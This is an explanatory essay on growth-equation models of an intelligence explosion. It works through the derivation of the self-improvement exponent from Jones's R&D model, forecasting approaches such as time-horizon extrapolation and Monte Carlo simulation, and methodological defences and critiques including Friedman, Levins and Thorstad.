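# Mathematical Models of an Intelligence Explosion: Their Assumptions, Their Critics and How to Test Them

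## How growth equations are used to forecast an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that happens because AI does the research that improves AI. Nobody has observed one, but economists, AI researchers and forecasters try to estimate whether one will happen. Many of them use a growth model, which is a set of equations that relates the speed of AI progress to AI's current capability and the inputs to research, mainly researchers and computing power. They borrow most of these equations from economic models of why countries grow richer.

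*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the feedback loop behind the equations. AI systems that are good at research and development enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Older technologies have had such loops too. For instance, better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips. The existence of a loop therefore doesn't show that an explosion will happen, and nearly all of the argument is about how strong the loop is.

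### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. His argument about design contains no rates, so that date does not follow from it.

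The argument also lacks a premise about how much harder each further improvement becomes. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor manages a further 5 per cent, the next machine 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably" because the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or a scarce input holds up the loop.

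Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking power an AI gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, where each neutron caused fissions that released some average number of new neutrons. When that average was below one, the neutron level rose for a while and then flattened out. At 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky chose the reactor as a simple process in which a small difference in one number separates levelling off from runaway growth, and did not claim that minds behave like uranium.

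Yudkowsky then described three views of the equivalent number for AI. On the first, it is well below one and progress fizzles out, because many computing problems demand exponentially more effort for each equal gain. Millions of artificial John von Neumanns might then achieve only a little more than one. On the second, the number is near one, and AI joins the world economy and gradually speeds it up. On the third, it is far above one and an intelligence explosion follows, because an AI could use its discoveries to make its own mind faster or larger, whereas humans could never use theirs to speed up their neurons or enlarge their brains. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could calculate the number precisely, but he asked for formal curves stated clearly enough that historical data could count against them.

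### The basic equation

The simplest such curve comes from one equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as the common form of recent growth models:

$$\dot{A} = kA^{r}$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI capability or efficiency, and $\dot{A}$ is its rate of change over time. The constant $k$ sets the general pace. The exponent $r$ measures how strongly the current level affects further improvement. When $A$ doubles, $\dot{A}$ grows by a factor of $2^r$. Economists call a number like $r$ an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that a one per cent change in one input causes while the other inputs stay the same.

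Dividing both sides of the equation by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate, $kA^{r-1}$. As $A$ rises, this rate falls if $r$ is below 1, stays constant if $r$ equals 1, and rises if $r$ is above 1. Each doubling of $A$ therefore takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before.

| Value of $r$ | Course of $A$ over time | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises with the square of time | 1.41 |
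| 0.9 | Rises with the tenth power of time | 1.07 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1 |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic, infinite at a definite date | 0.93 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic, infinite at a definite date | 0.5 |

Below 1, then, progress continues but slows in percentage terms. At exactly 1 it is exponential, like compound interest. Above 1 the growth is superexponential, which means that the percentage rate itself keeps rising. Since each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time that the previous one took, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and the solution of the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. How long it takes to arrive depends on just two numbers, the exponent and the current growth rate $g_0$:

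$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{(r-1)\,g_0}$$

If $A$ is now growing at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year, the singularity is 2 years away for $r = 1.5$, 10 years away for $r = 1.1$ and 100 years away for $r = 1.01$, while for $r = 1$ there is no singularity.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in the literal infinity. Proponents expect the equation to stop fitting at some point before $t^*$, much as exponential growth describes an animal population well until crowding sets in. Their claim is more modest: over some stretch of AI progress, perhaps a stretch covering many orders of magnitude, the hyperbola fits better than an exponential does. (Raising $A$ to a power is also only one possible choice of equation, and other choices can give superexponential growth with no singularity.)

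For this reason many researchers prefer to ask whether acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that growth would keep speeding up even if outside inputs such as human staff and computing power stayed fixed. In the basic equation, this happens whenever $r$ exceeds 1. Researchers use different terms for these outcomes. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that reaches infinity in finite time, whereas Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses "software-driven intelligence explosion" for any self-sustaining acceleration with fixed computing power and fixed human labour.

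### Where the exponent comes from

The basic equation offers no reason for $r$ to have one value rather than another. Most recent growth models get the exponent from an older equation for research in general. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, had noticed a conflict between theory and data. In the leading growth theories of the time, a larger research effort meant a permanently higher growth rate, and the record of the industrialised economies did not bear this out. He proposed a modified theory, whose central equation Ord writes as

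$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

In Jones's model, $A$ is the stock of useful ideas, $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is a constant that measures each researcher's productivity. The other two parameters matter most to the theory.

The parameter $\lambda$ (lambda), which is at most 1, represents the "stepping on toes" effect. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and need coordinating, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. With $\lambda = 0.5$, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of discovery by only 41 per cent.

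The parameter $\beta$ (beta), which is greater than 0, stands for "fishing out". Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. But past discoveries also make today's researchers more productive, and $\beta$ reflects the balance of the two effects. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, old ideas still help on balance, though less than proportionally. If it is greater than 1, the same researchers discover fewer new ideas per year as the stock of ideas grows.

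Dividing by $A$ again shows what follows. The growth rate of ideas is $\delta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, so with a fixed number of researchers it declines as ideas accumulate. To keep it steady, the number of researchers has to grow. On a steady path the two growth rates stand in a fixed proportion:

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \text{growth rate of } L$$

The ratio $\lambda/\beta$, called the returns to research, is the percentage by which $A$ grows for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort. If it is one half, a research workforce that expands by 4 per cent a year sustains 2 per cent growth in ideas. Jones concluded that long-run economic growth depends on things like population growth, which economists usually take as given. This model does not produce an explosion, because discoveries do not directly produce more researchers.

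With AI they might. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people can, and that they do all of it. Let $C$ be the computing power devoted to research, and let $A$ now stand for efficiency, the amount of research labour that each unit of computing power supplies. If $A$ doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The research workforce is therefore

$$L = CA$$

Putting this in place of $L$ in Jones's equation gives

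$$\dot{A} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Now hold computing power fixed, on the assumption that it grows much more slowly than efficiency. Then $\delta C^{\lambda}$ is just a constant, which can take the name $k$, and the result is the basic equation with

$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

A higher efficiency $A$ makes the next discovery harder in relative terms, but it also adds researchers. $\beta$ sets the size of the first effect and $\lambda$ the size of the second. The exponent is above 1 exactly when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, that is, when the returns to research are above 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the exponent is 1.1 and each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the last. If $\beta$ is 0.6 instead, the exponent is 0.9 and each doubling takes 7 per cent longer.

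The letter $r$ has different meanings in different papers. Tadepalli uses it for a ratio, which in the simplest case is $\lambda/\beta$, while Ord uses it for the exponent. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the ratio is 1.25 and the exponent is 1.1. The two are easy to confuse because the threshold is 1 in both notations.

Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec made the same substitution decades ago, for AI labour that speeds up the improvement of computer chips. The equation describes something narrower than Good had in mind, because $A$ measures efficiency and the result is more and more copies of equally able researchers rather than abler ones. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could work on making their successors cleverer as well as cheaper to run, but he adds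 that a model of efficiency alone does not model an actual intelligence explosion.

### Three ways to build a forecast

These growth models form one family, the research-economics equations. Their builders estimate how fast efficiency, staff and computing power have grown, use those figures to work out the returns to research, and check whether the loop passes the threshold. In a newer version, Cunningham and colleagues separate the efficiency of algorithms from the capability of the AI systems that result. In their baseline growth model, progress accelerates if two effects add up to more than one: the direct effect of existing algorithms on finding new ones, and the effect that runs through AI capability. Tadepalli, in another newer version, splits research into many tasks and distinguishes the share that AI can perform at all from the amount of work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks.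 In his model, both have to improve fast enough. Extra AI labour doesn't help if humans must still do some essential tasks, and if AI can perform more tasks but the stock of chips is fixed, each task gets fewer chips.

In a second approach, forecasters fit a curve to AI test scores over time and extend it, without modeling what makes the scores rise. Most of this work relies on two measures.

The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR has a collection of software and research tasks and knows how long each takes a skilled human. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI system built by Anthropic. METR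 considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon of the leading systems has doubled every four to seven months, according to the METR data that Tadepalli uses. Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes a little under three and a half doublings, so if the trend holds, AI systems will complete month-long tasks at a 50 per cent success rate between 14 and 24 months after the 16-hour measurement.

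The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes for each AI system from its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that OpenAI system a score of 167. Unlike the time horizon, the score has no natural unit and can be interpreted only by comparison with other systems' scores. Cunningham and colleagues, who use the index in their calculations, warn that both the index and the time horizon have flaws.

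An extended trend line includes only the feedback already present in the data. Simulations are meant to fix this by combining the two approaches. The best-known example is the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The model extrapolates the time horizon towards the point at which AI can take over research programming, and it lets AI speed up the research along the way. Because the inputs are uncertain, such simulations usually run thousands of times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, which produces a spread of answers. This is called Monte Carlo simulation. Tadepalli mixes the families by taking his equations from research economics, using the time-horizon trend to set one of the growth rates, and then running a Monte Carlo simulation.

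### Whether, how fast and when

These growth models do not all answer the same question, and the questions differ in how much a forecaster has to know.

Whether progress accelerates by itself depends only on the strength of the feedback loop. Two papers that start from Jones's equation show that this question is still open. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively find that the feedback loops are currently too weak for progress to accelerate by itself, but appear to be strengthening. Tadepalli's simulations produce an explosion in 49 per cent of runs. That figure reflects his uncertainty about the numbers in his equations, but not the possibility that the equations themselves are wrong.

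The threshold at 1 can mislead about how fast progress goes. If growth again starts at 100 per cent a year, the basic equation gives a tenfold gain in efficiency after 2.1, 2.3 and 2.6 years for exponents of 1.1, 1 and 0.9 respectively. Anyone living through that period would struggle to tell the cases apart. The gap is wider for a thousandfold gain, which takes 5, 7 and 10 years, but even the case that "fizzles" gets there within a decade. An AI company or a government may care more about that decade than about the curve's long-run behaviour.

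Forecasting the date of the explosion requires the most information. The equation $\dot{A} = kA^r$ measures time from when AI starts doing the research, but has no term for when that will be. Forecasters typically estimate that starting date by extrapolating a benchmark trend and judging which score is high enough. Errors in the trend, the judgement and the exponent all affect the final date.

### The usual assumptions

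Growth models, like every approach, depend on simplifications, and the people who build them generally know it. Tadepalli, for example, states that he assumes constant elasticities and holds computing power fixed, and he gives reasons for both choices. The table lists the most common assumptions. Few growth models make all of them, and some newer ones were built to relax one or two.

| Assumption | How it departs from reality |
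|---|---|
| Capability is one number | AI systems are much better at some research tasks than at others; Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year students could outdo a leading researcher. |
| Exponents stay constant | Returns change as particular gains run out: in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, code that runs at 50 per cent efficiency can improve by a factor of two at most. |
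| Improvement is continuous | Better AI systems arrive in steps, and one trip round the feedback loop can take months or years, as Ord points out. |
| AI labour replaces human labour | AI can take over some parts of research and not others, and the human share that remains can hold up the rest. |
| Computing power is fixed or grows on trend | AI companies buy more chips as their revenue grows, while shortages of electricity or capital can break a trend. |
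| Benchmark gains carry over to research | AI systems can improve on tasks with easily checked answers and still lack the judgement to choose a good research direction. |
| Nobody deliberately slows down | Companies can pause their own work, and governments can impose speed limits or ban some kinds of AI-driven research. |

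## The case for forecasting with simplified models

People who build growth models seldom claim that the equations are true. They usually argue that a forecaster who rejects the equations will rely on unwritten intuition instead, and that it is hard to see why this would produce better forecasts.

### Hidden assumptions

The best-known version of this argument comes from Joshua Epstein, who builds computer simulations of epidemics and societies. *Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already running a model in their head, so the only choice is whether to write it down. When such people ask Epstein whether he can validate his model, he asks whether they can validate theirs. A mental model also has assumptions, but nobody has checked whether they are consistent, what follows from them or how they relate to data.

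Even a cautious-sounding forecast can depend on an assumption that needs justifying, and without an equation the forecaster would probably not notice it. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to take over AI research and progress to continue afterwards at a steady percentage rate. On a fixed stock of chips, the basic equation $\dot{A} = kA^r$ gives steady growth only if $r$ is exactly 1, which means that the extra AI researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The forecaster may have a good reason to expect that balance, or may be counting on more chips.

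An explicit model also shows which unknown quantity deserves the most attention. Epstein recommends running a model over a wide range of inputs to find the uncertainties and thresholds that matter. With $r = 1.1$ and growth of 100 per cent a year, the basic equation puts the singularity 10 years away. If the true growth rate is 5 per cent lower, at 95 per cent a year, the answer becomes 10.5 years. If the true exponent is about 5 per cent lower, at 1.05, it becomes 20 years. A forecaster with limited research time should therefore spend it on the exponent, which is hard to see by intuition alone.

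### The "least bad" model

Writing a model down also lets other people find its mistakes. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made this argument in 2025, after the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Lifland and the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, conceded several mistakes and paid titotal 500 dollars for finding them, but kept their main conclusion. Lifland still thought their model was the "least bad" timelines model anyone had produced. Publishing it let readers like titotal see where the estimates came from and criticize them, and it gave other forecasters something to build on. He challenged the critics to do better.

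One reader replied that forecasts should not be judged relative to one another, since even the best may be worth very little. Lifland agreed that absolute quality matters too, but thought relative quality mattered quite a lot in deciding whether to publish. He also accepted that the number of parameters set by judgement was a reason to distrust the forecast. The model can still be defended on narrower grounds than the phrase "least bad" suggests, because if it is wrong, a critic can find where.

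Later events give the defence some support. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's old model had. The group traced much of the change to one component, a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it automates coding completely. Pundits who revise a prediction can rarely say which belief changed. Identifying the source of the change doesn't show that the new dates are right, however. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo, who helped build the original model, pushed his personal estimate back to 2028 in large part because of it. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the group merely fitted equations to opinions it already held.

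Someone who says only that AI will "transform research in the coming decades" will probably never be proved wrong. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that a vague claim is more likely to be true, but said that working out a specific hypothesis is valuable even when that hypothesis is unlikely.

### Friedman on false assumptions

The argument so far shows that explicit assumptions are better than hidden ones. But every growth model makes some assumptions that are known to be false, and the argument doesn't show that a forecaster can learn anything from those.

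The economist Milton Friedman gave a famous reply in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that a theory should be tested by whether its predictions agree with experience, regardless of whether its assumptions are realistic. One of his examples was the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum, an object dropped from rest falls a distance $s = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ in time $t$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula also works very well for a ball dropped from a roof, but it fails badly for a feather. The assumption of a vacuum is equally false in both cases, so checking whether it is true cannot show when to use the formula, and people learned that by dropping things instead.

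The standard objection is that nobody can test a model's predictions about an intelligence explosion. AI has never taken over AI research completely, so no growth model has a record of predicting what happens when it does. An equation could also fit decades of research by humans and fail once AI does the work, just as someone who had only ever dropped balls would be wrong about how feathers fall. Forecasters therefore can't use Friedman's argument to justify ignoring a model's assumptions, because those are most of what they can inspect when nobody can test the prediction.

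The objection is strong, but it doesn't rule out all knowledge of unprecedented events. Friedman himself counted a statement about the past as a prediction if the person making it didn't yet know the facts. Researchers can test a growth model this way, for example on the history of a field whose data its builders haven't used. Physicists have also predicted an unprecedented event. Fermi calculated that the first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky used as his illustration, would become able to sustain a chain reaction between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, and it did so once the 57th layer was in place. He could calculate this because he already understood neutrons and uranium atoms. Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands comparably well how hard it is to improve an AI's thinking.

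### Levins on robustness

The biologist Richard Levins proposed a way to examine false assumptions without waiting for the event. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) pointed out that a complete description of interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Even if someone solved the equations, the answer would be too complicated to mean anything. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision at once.

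It is hard to know whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins's answer, which he summarized as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", was to build several models of the same problem, each with different false assumptions but with a common biological idea. If they all lead to a similar result, that result is "robust", meaning that it does not depend much on the details of any one model.

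He gave an example of success and one of failure. The robust result was that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. Levins derived it from a model with two distinct habitats, then from one with a continuous range of environments, and then from one that included genes, which the first two had left out. The failure was the claim that species which breed faster have smaller populations on average. The standard equation for population growth does imply this. But suppose that predators also remove a constant fraction $p$ of the population per unit of time. If $b$ is the breeding rate and $K$ is the largest population that the environment can support, the population now settles at

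$$K\left(1 - \frac{p}{b}\right)$$

which is larger for fast breeders. One plausible addition reverses the conclusion, so Levins held that nobody could assert it as a fact of biology.

Whether a simplification is acceptable also depends on the question. The founders of population genetics assumed a constant environment, although they knew this was false. They wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolution, and the assumption did no harm there because selection that varies between two strengths has an intermediate effect. Levins could not make the same assumption because he was studying how species adapt to changing environments.

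Growth models of AI contain both sorts of assumption. The first example is the false assumption that computing power stays fixed. In the version of the basic equation derived from Jones's work, computing power affects only the constant $k$, not the exponent. If a model shows progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, adding chips makes the acceleration happen sooner, so the assumption is harmless to that conclusion. It does matter to a prediction of a slowdown, because a growing stock of chips can sustain steady progress even where a fixed stock cannot.

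An assumption is critical if replacing it with another plausible one changes the conclusion. One example is the assumption about how well researchers work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that, in the conventional growth model, forecasters infer an explosion if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it. That comparison gives an estimate of the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, but not of $\lambda$ itself, the "stepping on toes" parameter.

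| | Research parallelises fairly well | Research parallelises badly |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| $\beta$ | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Returns to research, $\lambda/\beta$ | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Exponent, $1+\lambda-\beta$ | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| Time to singularity, from growth of 100 per cent a year | 10 years | 50 years |
| Effect of ten times as many researchers on the rate of discovery | 3.2 times | 1.3 times |

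Both columns fit the same historical ratio, and progress accelerates in both, so the value of $\lambda$ doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. But it moves the date by 40 years, and by more if AI researchers also give a smaller initial boost, as the last row implies. Forecasting the date therefore requires a separate estimate of $\lambda$.

Philosophers of biology have argued for decades about how much robustness proves. Orzack and Sober's *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993) objected that if every model in the set is false, they may agree because of something they share, so their agreement need not be evidence of anything in nature. Weisberg's *Forty Years of 'The Strategy'* (2006) defended Levins's use of several idealised models, and Plutynski's *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* called robustness analysis a tool for confirmation,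 or for "something near enough". Levins may have claimed less than either side supposed. According to Taylor's *Socio-Ecological Webs and Sites of Sociality*, he never offered the method as a guarantee of truth.

Orzack and Sober's objection matters a good deal for AI, because Ord, Tadepalli, and Cunningham and colleagues all use equations derived from the one Jones published in 1995. Their growth models all contain a threshold between levelling off and acceleration partly because of this shared origin, so the models are not very independent. Agreement between one of them and a forecast built in a quite different way would be stronger evidence.

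### A worked example

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) make a serious forecast of this kind in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimate how much AI would progress, and how quickly, once AI can do all AI research. They hold computing power fixed, so all further progress comes from software, meaning better algorithms and data. Their estimate depends on three inputs.

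| Input | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | Pace of software progress just after AI takes over the research, relative to the recent pace | 2 to 32 times |
| Returns to research | Whether progress then speeds up (above 1) or slows down (below 1) | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Distance to limits | How far software can improve before it reaches its fundamental limits, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 to 16 years |

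Davidson and Houlden sample from these ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation. Every doubling within a range is equally likely, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. In each run, the returns start at the sampled value and fall as software approaches its limits.

The paper estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years would. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent overall rate, to which chips and software each contributed about half. Software alone must therefore make six years of its usual progress to deliver three years of overall progress.

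A short calculation shows where the 60 per cent comes from. If the pace stays constant after the initial jump, the initial speed-up must be at least 6 for progress to cover three years in one. The range from 2 to 32 spans four doublings, and about 2.4 of them lie above 6, which gives a probability of 60 per cent. The full simulation gives about the same number, so the returns to research, which people argue about most, hardly affect this result. They speed progress up in some runs and slow it down in others, and the effects roughly cancel. The initial speed-up matters much more. If its range were 1 to 10 instead, the same calculation would give 22 per cent.

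The paper describes its work as speculative and much influenced by guesswork. It assumes smooth trends, with no radically new kind of AI and no stall, and it probably understates the pace because it leaves out growth in computing power. It regards the distance to the limits as its most speculative input. In a discussion under the paper, one author explained that he had estimated how far efficiency could rise beyond the level of the human brain by interviewing various people about possible improvements, asking them to guess the size of the gains, and having others review the results. He agreed that a reader could reasonably think the true uncertainty is far wider than the simulated range, and therefore put more weight on very dramatic explosions.

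That admission affects the upper end of the results. The authors chose a range for the limits that stops at 16 years of progress, so no run can fit 30 years of progress into one year. The 60 per cent is also conditional on the equations being correct, as is Tadepalli's 49 per cent, and on AI already doing all the research.

### Dates and conditions

Davidson and Houlden estimate how fast progress would go once AI does the research, but not when that will happen. The AI Futures Project uses a growth model to predict when AI systems will reach milestones such as full automation of coding.

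Many economists claim only that growth accelerates if a certain quantity exceeds a threshold, and they may leave it to others to find out whether it does. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study two feedback loops. Progress in one field of research helps the others, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar threshold. Trammell and Korinek, who review several strands of the literature on the economics of full automation, find that automating all production, so that machines can make more machines, robustly leads to much faster growth. Automating research would speed up the change, but may not cause it by itself. "Robustly" has much the same meaning here as in Levins.

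A claim of this sort can be well founded even if nobody can give a date. Epstein gives the example of plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but cannot predict when or where the next one will happen. Yudkowsky similarly hoped to learn whether self-improving AI could pass the critical point, but thought that people probably cannot know the date of an intelligence explosion.

A conditional claim can be correct but of little use. A government that must decide whether to have emergency powers ready by 2028 learns nothing from a threshold until someone measures the quantity to be compared with it. Some economists add numbers for this reason. Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, that produced a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes that AI has fully automated software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors.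 Quoting the six years without that assumption turns a conditional result into a dated forecast, which the economists did not make.

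## The case against trusting detailed growth models

Some critics of these forecasts doubt that AI can improve itself as fast as the growth models allow. Others doubt that a detailed model can reliably forecast something that has never happened, and they would say the same about a model of the economy or the climate. The first objection, if right, makes an explosion less likely, while the second makes the forecasts less informative without making an explosion more or less likely.

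### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not supported their assumptions about growth. He disputes the strong claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude above the human average. He sets aside weaker economic claims, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. A reader could accept his conclusion and still agree with Davidson and Houlden that a few years of AI progress may well happen in one.

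Much depends on how long the acceleration lasts. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and by 2019 the United Nations was projecting that the population would level off at about 11 billion. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI could sustain explosive growth.

Thorstad begins with the principle that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. But that starting probability depends heavily on which past events one compares an intelligence explosion with, and Yudkowsky collected some very different comparisons. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and concluded that another jump in growth was perhaps already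 overdue. An online commentator grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true. Yudkowsky took this disagreement as a sign that an intelligence explosion is too unlike any past event for such comparisons to settle much. If so, Thorstad can't simply assume a low starting probability and must rely mostly on his other reasons.

He next argues that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. He thinks AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

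Growth models already include this effect, as the parameter $\beta$, and Thorstad acknowledges that some advocates build it in. The outcome depends on whether the research workforce grows fast enough to compensate, and his chip example supports the advocates. Transistor counts doubled every two years for 43 years, or 21.5 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, which is only 4.2 doublings. Transistor counts doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which puts the returns to research at about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If better chips alone had supplied the extra chip researchers, Jones's equation would have predicted acceleration, even though each doubling was harder than the last. Returns in AI software could be much lower than in chips, though.

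Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. However much engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster if they cannot speed up the rest. Software may already be close to the best that is possible, and better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations that take time to build. Yudkowsky had answered similar points in 2013, arguing that a capable AI would look for ways round an obstacle and could start with improvements that need no new factories, such as making better use of the chips it already has. That is a good reason to expect fewer bottlenecks, but not to expect none. A more useful reply may be that a tenfold speed-up still delivers ten years of progress in one year, so a forecaster needs to know how much a bottleneck limits the speed-up.

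Physics also sets a limit. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing in more of them creates heat that chips can't safely handle. Yudkowsky agreed that such limits exist but thought the human brain was nowhere near them. A neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, and the brain gives off roughly a million times more heat per operation than thermodynamics requires, so he judged that thinking a million times faster should be physically possible. Forecasters can't infer from these facts how much of that speedup engineers could achieve, or how soon.

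The last of the five reasons concerns what growth models measure. Thorstad reports that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, computing power has risen exponentially while performance has risen only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

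But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. In the Elo system, which rates chess players, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade therefore improves linearly in points but exponentially in odds. Thorstad challenged advocates to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which came out after his paper, is a candidate, though a task that takes a human twice as long doesn't necessarily require twice the intelligence. Growth models of efficiency avoid the problem by counting copies of AI researchers, but they leave out smarter ones.

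### Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then examines two well-known arguments for an explosion. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he claimed that a fairly small advantage in design ability over the average person allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy improvements, cannot show that the proportion holds through many rounds of self-improvement. Chalmers also moves from a claim about design ability to one about intelligence, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

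Both criticisms seem right, but Chalmers's conclusion might still have better support elsewhere. Yudkowsky argued that any account of how hard improvements are to make has to fit the record of human engineers, who improved chips exponentially for decades. It would be a strange coincidence if the difficulty rose sharply just when AI took over the research.

The other argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains this equation:

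$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is quality-weighted design effort, and recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might stay low because engineers could, for instance, simplify the first digital copy of a human brain, train an AI on the whole Library of Congress, or buy more hardware. Thorstad finds these steps plausible but sees no reason to think they would add up to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might be enough, but Thorstad thinks this restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

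Thorstad's sharpest criticism is of Bostrom's assumption that an AI system's capacity $I$ had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort. This would imply that recalcitrance falls as $1/I$. If AI then does the design work, so that effort rises in proportion to $I$, the rate of change is proportional to $I^2$, and growth is hyperbolic. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, citing the 18-fold rise in chip research, and concludes that once this is corrected, the history would not support even exponential growth.

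That conclusion doesn't follow for transistor counts. With returns to research of about 5, the correction lowers the exponent from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives a singularity. Thorstad also needs his premise that intelligence grows much more slowly than transistor counts, so the dispute over Bostrom depends on how to measure intelligence.

### Structural error

Even if researchers settled all of this and knew every number in a growth model, its equations could still be wrong. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) use "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which a model's equations are exactly right. Tadepalli's 49 per cent is a probability only in that world, and anyone who quotes it as a real-world probability implicitly assumes that the equations are perfect.

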